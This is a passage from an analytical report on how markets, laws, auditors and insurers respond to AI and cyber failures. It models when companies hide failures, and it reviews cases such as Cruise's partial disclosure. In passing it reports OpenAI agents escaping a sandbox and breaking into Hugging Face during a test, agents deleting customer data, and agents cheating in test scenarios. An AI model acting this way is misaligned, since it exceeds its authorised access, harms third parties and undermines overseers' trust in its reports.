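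But Google also gave a presentation about AI in Paris that day, which many people found disappointing, and Microsoft had unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's technology the day before. Investors may have concluded that Google was falling behind in its most profitable business, and could have done so even if the advertisement had been accurate. An event study can't divide one day's abnormal return among several pieces of news. The size of the fall is also a reason to doubt that the mistake caused all of it, since one wrong fact about a telescope is very weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong.

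### What cyberattacks add

Cyberattacks are a useful comparison because they are also technical failures that expose customers to harm, and economists have studied far more of them. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 attacks on US listed companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies lost an average of $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days.

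Those large sums may be small percentages of the companies' value. For a company worth $100 billion, $309 million is about 0.3%, and a few very large companies can dominate an average in dollars.

Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, studied the same years and found an average abnormal return of −0.89%. This was highly statistically significant by the usual calculation, but not after they corrected for two problems. Share prices vary more than usual when there is important news, so a test based on their ordinary variation underestimates the noise. Companies that suffer cyberattacks also tend to resemble each other, so their shares often move together for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

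The second problem can matter a great deal even when the shares are only slightly correlated. In the earlier example, 120 unrelated events gave a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a loss of 0.89% would be nearly three standard errors from zero. If the correlation between each pair of events were just 0.05, the standard error would rise to about 0.8 points, and the same loss would be only about one standard error from zero. Any event study of AI failures faces this problem, because many of the companies are in the same industry and their shares react to the same news about AI.

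The best estimate is still an average loss of 0.89%, so the correction doesn't show that cyberattacks are harmless to shareholders, but the data are also compatible with no average loss. An earlier version of the study, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), covered 119 companies, so the sample wasn't large.

Some kinds of attack had a clearer effect. Data breaches cost companies 1.3% on average, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%. Maréchal and colleagues found no significant effect of ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment.

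These studies count only attacks that became public, and companies withhold some. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) uses mandatory reports, which leave companies less choice. Since 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report any cybersecurity incident that a reasonable investor would consider important. Block found 54 such reports from 36 companies. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the report and five trading days after it.

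Nearly all of that came from small companies. Those worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%. This fits the pattern that Song and colleagues found for AI failures, but the figures are rough. Block did not subtract the market's movement from the returns, so a poor week for all small companies would look like a reaction to the incident. Fifteen of the companies also reported more than once, so the 54 reports are not independent.

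If AI failures follow the same pattern, an agent that deletes a customer's data could matter a lot to shareholders of a small software company and barely be noticed by those of a company the size of Google.

### Severity or publicity?

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found larger losses when an attack was more severe and when influential outlets, such as the *Financial Times* and CNN, covered it. The two effects are hard to separate because those outlets are more likely to cover severe attacks. Wide coverage may lower the price by reaching more investors, or it may just reflect serious damage.

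Maréchal and colleagues detected no difference based on whether a story first appeared on Reuters, on Twitter or elsewhere. But which source first reported an attack is a weak indicator of how far the news later spread. The researchers chose not to use the number of articles as a measure because investors could not have known on the first day how many there would be.

The evidence that the loss depends on the kind of incident is therefore stronger than the evidence that it depends on publicity. Among the AI failures, inaccurate systems cost shareholders more than unsafe ones, although an unsafe system may do people more harm. One possible reason is that customers stop paying for a product that gives wrong answers, while many of the people hurt by an unsafe or unfair system were never its customers.

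Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found that first-time attacks cost companies more than repeated ones. They call the response to first attacks an overreaction, but that claim needs more support, because a first failure should change investors' beliefs more than a later one, as in the earlier example of a hidden defect. If investors had overreacted, the price should recover as they learn more. Losses were also larger at companies with stronger data protection. The earlier counting model predicts something similar, because a failure lowers a high estimate more than a low one.

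### When one company's failure moves another's shares

A company's failure can lower or raise its competitors' share prices. Investors may worry that the competitors have the same weakness, or expect them to gain customers. In July 2020, the chipmaker Intel announced long delays to its next generation of chips. Its shares fell sharply and those of its competitor AMD rose, as Johannesson and colleagues describe.

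Durongkadej and colleagues found that when banks had AI incidents, the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. That suggests investors became slightly warier of other financial companies, but with only five incidents, the loss could easily be chance. Larger gains and losses could also have mostly cancelled out. Islam and others, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, found that trading and uncertainty increased at competitors of companies that suffered cyberattacks, but this doesn't show whether the competitors' share prices rose or fell.

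Spillover can also distort an event study. Suppose the researcher in the worked example had compared the company with an index of its competitors, and the failure had raised that index by 0.5%. The company's expected return would be 0.6 points too high (1.2 × 0.5), so the estimated loss from the failure would be 0.6 points too large. If the failure had lowered the competitors' shares, the estimated loss would be too small. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving the affected competitors out of the index or checking the result against the market alone.

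They expect this problem to be worse for AI, because one announcement can affect several industries. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell.

More recently, on 4 December 2026, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 8% and those in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by 12% after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Nvidia's chief executive had testified at a difficult Senate hearing the day before. We can't tell from the share prices how much of either fall was due to OpenAI.

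### Do investors demand extra returns for AI risk?

Investors might also react before anything goes wrong, by paying less for shares exposed to AI risks. The lower price would give them a higher average return as compensation. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for this using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the articles' topics into types of risk and measured how much coverage each type received every day. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in that coverage, and checked whether the most sensitive shares earned higher returns.

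They did so reliably for only one type of risk, misinformation. The shares most sensitive to that risk earned about half a percentage point more per month than the least sensitive, after standard adjustments. This result probably reflects uncertainty about policy rather than concern about AI giving false answers. Coverage in that category peaked mainly when governments acted on AI, such as when the European Union passed its AI Act, so Shen interprets the extra return as compensation for that uncertainty.

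Shen had no result for AI system failures because the articles did not yield a usable measure of them. The theory suggests that any extra return would be small. Someone who owns shares in 500 companies loses little when one company's agent fails, and so has no reason to demand a higher return for that risk. That company's shares could still fall sharply.

### OpenAI's customers after July 2026

OpenAI was a private company in July 2026 and had no public share price, so any penalty would have to show up in its costs, its revenue or its dealings with investors. The immediate costs were small. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI had used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate the break-in. Experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, with about $7 million a safe guess. A company with $50 billion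 in annual revenue takes in $7 million in about 75 minutes, and OpenAI may simply have moved the computing from other research.

OpenAI's revenue grew strongly at first. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that it rose by 50% between the second and third quarters. The data company TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimates that annualised revenue rose by 13.4% in the four weeks to 24 September, then by only 1.9% between 2 October and 25 November. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini describes, annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's target.

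The July break-in is unlikely to be the main cause of the stall, because customer spending kept growing for two months afterward. OpenAI also faced stronger competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. The *Journal* partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, but that doesn't fully explain the stall, because growth had slowed in October and the model came out in November.

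The figures are rough. Annualised revenue is usually one period's revenue scaled up to a year, so $4.2 billion in a month becomes about $50 billion. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. TickerTrends put the November figure at $56.25 billion, about $6 billion above the *Journal*'s, and its estimates jump by 9% in the eight days between the two periods it compares.

The incident may have cost OpenAI some revenue despite strong growth after July, since revenue might otherwise have grown faster. OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, which could have hidden some losses. Contracts can also delay a reaction. If business customers sign for a year at a time and their contracts end evenly through the year, only about a third would have had a chance to leave between late July and late November. But OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses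 doubled in the third quarter, so a mass departure of business customers seems very unlikely.

Many of those customers could have left easily. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Of those that paid either company, 52% paid both, and 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between the two companies' models as minimal.

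OpenAI's share had already fallen that April, three months before the break-in, so a further fall after July would not be enough to show that the incident drove customers away. As The Decoder explains, the index counts how many companies pay each supplier, not how much they spend, so a steady share could hide reduced spending. A business that moved 90% of its spending to Anthropic but kept one OpenAI subscription would still count as a customer of both. Customers worried about rogue agents also had less reason to switch to Anthropic, which disclosed intrusions by its own models in July.

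### Listing plans

The break-in may not be why OpenAI decided against selling shares to the public in 2026. The company had been considering a delay until 2027 since at least June, before the break-in, because technology shares were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad moment to sell shares. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, links the remark to the alarm that followed a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic the week before.

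By December, OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation it was seeking. Forlini suggests slower revenue growth as one reason, and OpenAI was also on course to spend $45 billion more than it took in that year. In August, Forlini had predicted that OpenAI's handling of the break-in would probably affect its share price when it listed, but this can't be checked until the company goes public.

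Anthropic's listing is the closest thing to a test so far. The company went public in November, four months after disclosing its models' intrusions, and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which Landymore describes as slightly lower than expected. By 4 December, its shares were trading 45% above the listing price. Investors may have valued the company slightly lower because of the intrusions, but they were still willing to buy its shares.

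## Does the threat of lost trust make companies more reliable or more secretive?

The threat of lost trust can do either, because a company that expects to lose customers over a visible failure has a reason both to prevent failures and to hide them. Which choice serves it better depends largely on how likely a hidden failure is to come out. Evidence from cyberattacks suggests that companies disclose milder attacks and keep quiet about more severe ones. By December 2026, governments had begun to make AI failures harder to hide, but California's reporting law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

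### The case for each view

One argument that the threat makes companies more reliable is that an unreliable agent keeps failing, so a company would have to hide its failures again and again. Those failures often hurt outsiders, who notice. Within a day, PocketOS's customers discovered that their bookings were missing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own tests. A cover-up that is discovered can also do more harm than the failure itself. In the money-passing game described earlier, participants took much longer to trust a partner who had lied and kept their money than one who had only kept it.

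People who expect companies to become more secretive can reply that preventing failures is expensive and may not work, so staying silent is easier. Nobody knows how to build an agent that never makes a destructive mistake, and the developer often has the only full record of what its agent did. Many failures happen in internal tests, or harm a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement or thinks the mistake was their own. In July 2026, according to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed models escaping containment. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar escape days later. Meta's earlier silence was therefore poor evidence that its models were under control.

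### A model of the choice

The two views differ mainly on how often hidden failures come out, and a simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose an agent has a probability p of failing seriously this year, and a visible failure costs its maker R in lost customers, compensation and market value. The company can spend c on safety work that lowers the probability to q. Compared with doing nothing and letting any failure become public,

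gain from investing = (p − q) × R − c

Or the company can spend k on secrecy, for instance on restricting access to logs and getting customers to sign confidentiality agreements. A hidden failure still comes out with probability v, and exposure then costs an extra penalty D on top of R, because people punish the cover-up too. So

gain from hiding = p × [(1 − v) × R − v × D] − k

Let p be 10%, q 4%, R $100 million, c $5 million, k $1 million and D $50 million. Investing gains 6% × 100 − 5 = $1 million. If 30% of hidden failures come out, hiding gains 10% × (70 − 15) − 1 = $4.5 million. These figures are invented, but they show how the choice changes with v and R:

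| Chance that a hidden failure comes out (v) | Cost of a visible failure (R) | Gain from investing | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $100m | $1m | $4.5m |
| 50% | $100m | $1m | $1.5m |
| 70% | $100m | $1m | −$1.5m |
| 30% | $200m | $7m | $11.5m |
| 50% | $200m | $7m | $6.5m |

With R at $100 million, investing beats hiding once v is above about 53%.

A harsher market can encourage hiding failures more than it encourages reliability. When v is 30%, doubling R raises the gain from investing by $6 million and the gain from hiding by $7 million. The market can punish only visible failures, and a company that hides has a 10% × 30% = 3% chance of one, while a company that invests and is open about its failures has a 4% chance. A customer who judged by public failures would therefore trust the secretive company more, although its agent fails two and a half times as often.

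Raising R makes investing more attractive relative to hiding only if v, the share of hidden failures that come out, is greater than q/p, the share of failures that safety work can't prevent. Here q/p is 40%. If v is 50%, doubling R is enough to make investing the better choice.

A company can also invest in preventing failures and hide those that still occur. With the original figures and v at 30%, doing both gains only $2.2 million, because a company that expects to hide most of its failures saves less by preventing them. But if R rises above about $228 million, doing both becomes the best choice, so a very harsh market can make agents more reliable and companies more secretive.

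The model assumes that the company knows these probabilities and that its managers care about its total gain. Hiding is more attractive to a manager who expects to change jobs before a failure becomes public, because that manager will give v and D less weight than the company should, whereas the risk of prison for a cover-up will lead a manager to give D more weight.

### Why silence isn't always bad news

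Customers could defeat secrecy by assuming the worst of any company that says nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 how this could force everyone to disclose. If customers know that every company has information about its own failures, the company with the best record will publish it so that customers don't mistake it for an average one. That lowers the average among the silent companies, so the next best has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the company with the worst record has nothing to gain by publishing.

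Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why companies often don't disclose bad news. Customers may not know whether a company has any bad news to report, and a company that has had no failures usually can't prove it, so its silence looks the same as that of a company hiding a failure.

Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and investors know how many have had a failure but not which ones. Of the failures, 60% are minor and lower a company's value by $10 million, and 40% are serious and lower it by $100 million. Investors mark down every silent company by the average loss they think it is hiding:

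| Companies that have had a failure | Markdown for a silent company | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4.6m | All keep quiet |
| 500 | $28.6m | Disclose minor failures, hide serious ones |
| 1,000 | $100m | Disclose minor failures, gain nothing by hiding serious ones |

With 100 failures, even a company with a minor one does better to stay silent and accept the $4.6 million markdown than to disclose and lose $10 million. With 500, that company does better to disclose, but one with a serious failure still saves more than $70 million by staying silent, like the companies that have had none. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning holds only when every company has had a failure.

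AI agents are probably closest to the middle row. Customers know that every agent makes small mistakes, so a company loses little trust by admitting to one. But they don't know whether a particular company has had a disaster. A company that publishes a long list of minor incidents may therefore look open while withholding a disaster that would change a customer's decision.

### The cyberattacks that companies withheld

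*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) tested Dye's prediction on 276 cyberattacks against 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, outsiders discovered the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. The remaining cases fitted neither description.

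Shares fell further when outsiders found the attack:

| How the attack came out | Change in share price over three days | Change over a month |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Company withheld it and outsiders found it | −1.47% | −3.56% |

The gap may exist because companies hide worse attacks, as Dye's theory predicts, or because investors punish the concealment. Amir and colleagues favour the first explanation because two other measures of severity support it: the companies' own estimates of the damage, and an index based on the kind of data stolen, the number of records and the source of the attack. But they accept that part of the fall may reflect damage to the company's reputation and the risk of being sued for concealing the attack.

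Whether hiding an attack pays depends on why the withheld attacks led to larger losses. If they were no worse than the disclosed ones, hiding an attack would have made the loss about five times as large when it came out. Hiding would then pay only if fewer than about 20% of hidden attacks came out (0.72/3.56), even if hiding itself cost nothing. If the withheld attacks were more severe and investors added no penalty for hiding, a company would lose nothing by trying to hide one.

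Amir and colleagues also estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. The estimate assumes that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would disclose. The largest loss is then twice the average, or 1.44%, and 1.44/3.56 is about 40%. Without this assumption, their method gives only a minimum of about 20%. The 40% figure suggests that managers wait for suspicion to build, but it is not a precise threshold.

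The sample includes only hidden attacks that later came out. Severe attacks may be more likely to surface because they leave more victims, which would make the 47 worse than the average hidden attack. Two days is also a short time to investigate a break-in, so some of these companies may have intended to disclose. But the retailer Target took about three weeks to confirm the theft of 40 million customers' card details, and did so only after other people had revealed it.

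Companies that did not disclose cyberattacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a shorter account by the same researchers for a Columbia Law School blog, adds that companies usually justify silence by calling the attack too small to matter, but that the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits.

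A clear legal duty to report attacks seems to change managers' behaviour. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied whether managers traded their company's shares while they knew about an attack and investors didn't. Managers were less likely to trade when state law clearly required them to report the attack than when disclosure was left to their judgement.

### Reputation over many years

A company that plans to sell agents for a decade could lose future customers as well as current ones if it loses their trust. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a company whose product quality depends on its past investment and whose reputation is the market's belief about that quality. If customers learn mainly from bad news, as they do with agent failures, the company's incentive to invest grows with its reputation, because it has more reputation to lose.

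By the same reasoning, a company with a bad reputation has little incentive to improve. Customers assume it isn't investing in reliability, so it gains nothing by investing, and their low opinion turns out to be right. Economists call this a reputation trap. One early failure can push a new company into it, even if the company would have become reliable with time.

*Censorship and Reputation* (Hauser, 2023) gives this company a second option, which is to pay to suppress bad news. If suppression costs less than investment, the company never invests, because a bad product can never cost it more than the price of hiding the faults. Customers work this out and the company loses its reputation, so it would be better off if it couldn't hide anything.

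If hiding failures costs somewhat more than investing, the result can reverse. The company may hide its early failures to stay out of the reputation trap, then invest so that it doesn't have to keep paying to hide new ones. Suppose a very patient company starts with a 20% chance of having a good product, and investing costs 30% of what it could earn with a perfect reputation. By Hauser's formulas, the most it can earn on average, after costs, is about 0% of that maximum when hiding is cheap and 70% when hiding is moderately expensive. When hiding is impossible, the figure is at most 42% under the assumptions Hauser uses for illustration.

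These are the best outcomes for the company, and Hauser finds that worse ones are often possible under the same conditions. If customers are convinced that the company won't invest, it may still end up in a trap. An outcome that is profitable for the company also isn't necessarily safe for its customers. Hiding early failures lets a company survive long enough to improve, but until then its first customers trust it too much. That may be acceptable for a restaurant with a few bad reviews, one of Hauser's examples, but not for an agent that can delete a hospital's records.

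Hauser also assumes that hidden news never comes out, so only the cost of suppression discourages companies from hiding it. If the news might come out and concealment were penalized, a company could expect to lose by hiding it even if suppression cost nothing.

Some concealment may make the remaining information more accurate. Sun's *A dynamic model of censorship* distinguishes conclusive bad news, which proves that a performer is bad, from inconclusive bad news, which good performers can also have. Hiding conclusive news hurts whoever has to judge the performer. Hiding inconclusive news can help, because good performers in the model work harder to hide it than bad ones do, so the news that gets through is a better sign of a real problem. For AI agents, this is an argument against publicising every minor error, but not against requiring companies to report that an agent ignored an instruction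 and broke into another company.

### What reporting laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

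SB 53 covers very few agent failures. An incident generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, causes catastrophic harm, or involves some dangerous deception by a model outside a test. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a safety evaluation and injured nobody. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The PocketOS deletion wouldn't have met the threshold either.

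Customers may never learn of even a reported incident. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be honest, because it doesn't lose customers by reporting an incident. But because the summary won't name companies, it can only change people's trust in the industry as a whole, so a competitor with no incidents shares the damage caused by a company with ten.

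The penalties are small for a large developer. They can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and OpenAI takes in that much about every ten minutes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it, which OpenAI disputed. State officials would not say whether they were investigating.

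Employees can also reveal failures. If each person who knows about a failure has a 2% chance of revealing it, a secret shared by 20 people comes out 33% of the time, and one shared by 40 comes out 55% of the time. In the model, a company hides failures at the first rate and invests in reliability at the second. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law now mainly covers employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a failure may not be protected.

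California may go further. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting and for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also argues that the state needs enough information about serious incidents. These were still proposals in December.

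The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly than California's law and allows much larger fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including serious harm to people or property. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act adds serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue in August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The reports still go to officials, not customers, and it is less clear how far the duty covers models that a company is still testing. A separate reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing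 the rules for those systems.

Most companies that use agents face no such duty. An agent's mistake isn't necessarily a cybersecurity incident, so the US reporting rule for listed companies may not cover it. Oxford Economics' *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* (2026) reviewed financial companies' filings and found a lack of transparency about AI incidents.

### Auditors and public tests

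In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the underlying accord isn't binding.

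An auditor helps by finding failures that would otherwise stay hidden. In the model, 30% of hidden failures come out anyway. An auditor would have to find a third of the rest to raise that share, v, to 53% and make investing the better choice. The auditor would also have to report the failures to someone who can act on them. Reporting only to the company's board may lead to better safety work, but customers still won't learn about the failures.

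How much an auditor can find depends on who decides where to look. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, and they learned a lot about what the agents did but little about what the company knew. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

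An auditor that a company pays and can replace also has a reason to be lenient. Two California laws passed in 2026 address this. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety. State agencies were still implementing both laws in December.

Public tests depend less on the company's cooperation. In early December, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Customers can use these figures before anything goes wrong, and a company that improves its agent can gain trust without waiting for a competitor to fail.

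The tracker also gives the number of runs, which news reports lack. But it measures behaviour in tests that Gray Swan designed, so a low score doesn't mean that an agent rarely deletes files in ordinary use. A company could also train its model to do well on similar scenarios. The tests make an agent's faults harder to hide, but they can't reveal what it has already done to customers, as incident reports can.

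### Insurance

Insurance can reward both reliability and candour. Suppose an insurer pays $60 million of the $100 million cost of every failure that a company reports. A fair premium is $6 million if the chance of failure is 10% and $2.4 million if safety work cuts it to 4%. Investing in that work still gains the company $1 million, as it did without insurance, because the company saves on premiums as well as on its own share of the losses. A company that hides a failure gives up the $60 million, so an insured company would lose $1.5 million by planning to hide.

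Insurance makes investing in reliability more profitable than hiding failures only if the insurer knows how reliable the agent is. If it set premiums by past claims, a company that hid its failures would have a clean record and pay $2.4 million instead of $6 million. Hiding would then gain the company $2.1 million, again more than investing would. The insurer therefore has to test the agent or inspect the company's records, which makes it a kind of auditor with its own money at risk. A company that intends to hide its failures can also go without insurance unless its customers or the law require it.

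The market for AI insurance is young. Specialist insurers such as AIUC and Armilla sell cover for AI errors and assess the systems they insure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the company to bear the whole loss, which raises R without making failures easier to detect. Policies also tend to cover compensation and repairs but not the loss of customers who stop trusting the product, so they can't remove the main reason for secrecy.

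### What aviation and hospitals have learned

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, recommended reporting AI incidents through a system modelled on those in healthcare and transport, as Mondaq describes. Both fields have tried to make it less risky for people who know what went wrong to say so.

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

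NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation was not a crime, did not cause an accident and was the pilot's first in five years. NASA has received about two million reports and uses them to warn of problems such as confusing charts and runway markings.

It's hard to say how many lives this has saved. By the industry and government's own estimate, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but better equipment, training and data from flight recorders also contributed. The number of reports can't show whether flying is getting safer either, since it also rises when pilots become more willing to report. The clearest success is the reporting itself, because most of these mistakes would otherwise have left no public trace.

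The limits on the pilots' protection matter as much as the protection. In the model, suppose customers and regulators forgave honest companies so readily that an openly reported failure cost $40 million instead of $100 million, while a discovered cover-up still cost $150 million. Hiding failures would lose the company $1.5 million and investing in prevention would lose it $2.6 million, so it would report its failures and do nothing to prevent them. Aviation avoids this by protecting reports of mistakes that did no damage and leaving the cost of crashes unchanged. An equivalent rule for agents would protect a company that reports a deletion it caught in time, but would not excuse a company that destroyed a customer's data.

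Honesty about serious harm has also proved affordable for hospitals. Starting in 2001, the University of Michigan's health system investigated patients' injuries, told patients what had happened and offered compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Claims also took less time to settle and cost the hospitals less.

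The researchers compared the same hospitals before and after the change, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not have caused all of the decline. The study is good evidence that candour need not lead to financial ruin. But it measured claims and costs, not medical errors, so it is weak evidence that candour makes care safer. The findings also may not apply well to AI companies, since a hospital discloses an error to one patient at a time, while an AI company that admits a flaw may be telling millions of customers.

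Asking people to report failures is also not enough. The US health department's inspector general found in 2012 that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events in which care harmed Medicare patients, largely because they didn't think the rest needed reporting. An AI company's engineers may likewise treat the deletion of a test database as just a bug to fix, even though the next customer would consider it a warning.

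### When liability encourages silence

Making companies pay for the harm their agents do can encourage reliability, but it also makes failures more expensive to admit. Amir and colleagues point out that lawsuits follow almost every data breach that becomes public, whoever reveals it. A company that keeps a breach secret may avoid being sued, so its expected legal costs can be lower than if it disclosed the breach.

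The risk of being sued can also encourage companies to disclose. In the same study, companies in high-tech industries, which the researchers treated as more likely to face lawsuits, were more likely to disclose attacks, perhaps because shareholders can sue over concealing an attack as well as over the attack itself. But industry is a crude measure of legal risk, since high-tech companies also differ from others in how closely outsiders watch them.

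In the model, the effect of liability depends heavily on which act triggers it. With v at 30%, hiding has a $3.5 million advantage over investing. An extra $100 million in damages for every failure that becomes public widens that advantage to $4.5 million. Charging the same $100 million only when a company is caught hiding a failure narrows it to $0.5 million, and if the charge is above about $117 million, investing is the better option.

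## What have AI companies done after visible failures?

Within days or weeks of a visible failure, AI companies have usually changed the part of the system that failed. Full accounts have taken longer, and in the worst case, at the robotaxi company Cruise, a regulator revealed the most damaging fact. But OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some failures that nobody outside the companies seems to have noticed.

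| Failure | Who made it public | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian (2023) | A state regulator | 22 days |
| Replit agent deletes a live database (2025) | The customer | About a day |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (2026) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days for the attack, 8 for OpenAI's part in it |
| Six other OpenAI incidents (2025–26) | OpenAI | Up to 11 months |
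| Anthropic model sends police a false tip (2026) | Anthropic | 10 to 14 weeks |

### A crash that Cruise only half described

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then, with her still underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

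Cruise told journalists about the human driver and said its own car had braked hard, but it didn't mention the dragging. Its written report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, left the dragging out too. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff played video of the crash without explaining what it showed, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part that ended with the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not conclude that anyone had set out to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

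Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, including a criminal fine of $500,000. The company lost far more when California suspended its permit on 24 October 2023. Two days later, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

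Concealment was only part of the cause. California said it ordered the suspension because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented how safe they were. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding the service. Still, another driver's mistake had started the crash, and Cruise could have made that point much more convincingly by telling the whole story.

The technical fix was quick by comparison. In November 2023, Cruise updated the software in all 950 of its cars to make them stay still after a crash like this one. It estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's staff had seen the defect on video, but passengers and regulators went on trusting the cars for the three weeks before the suspension.

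### Replit's apology

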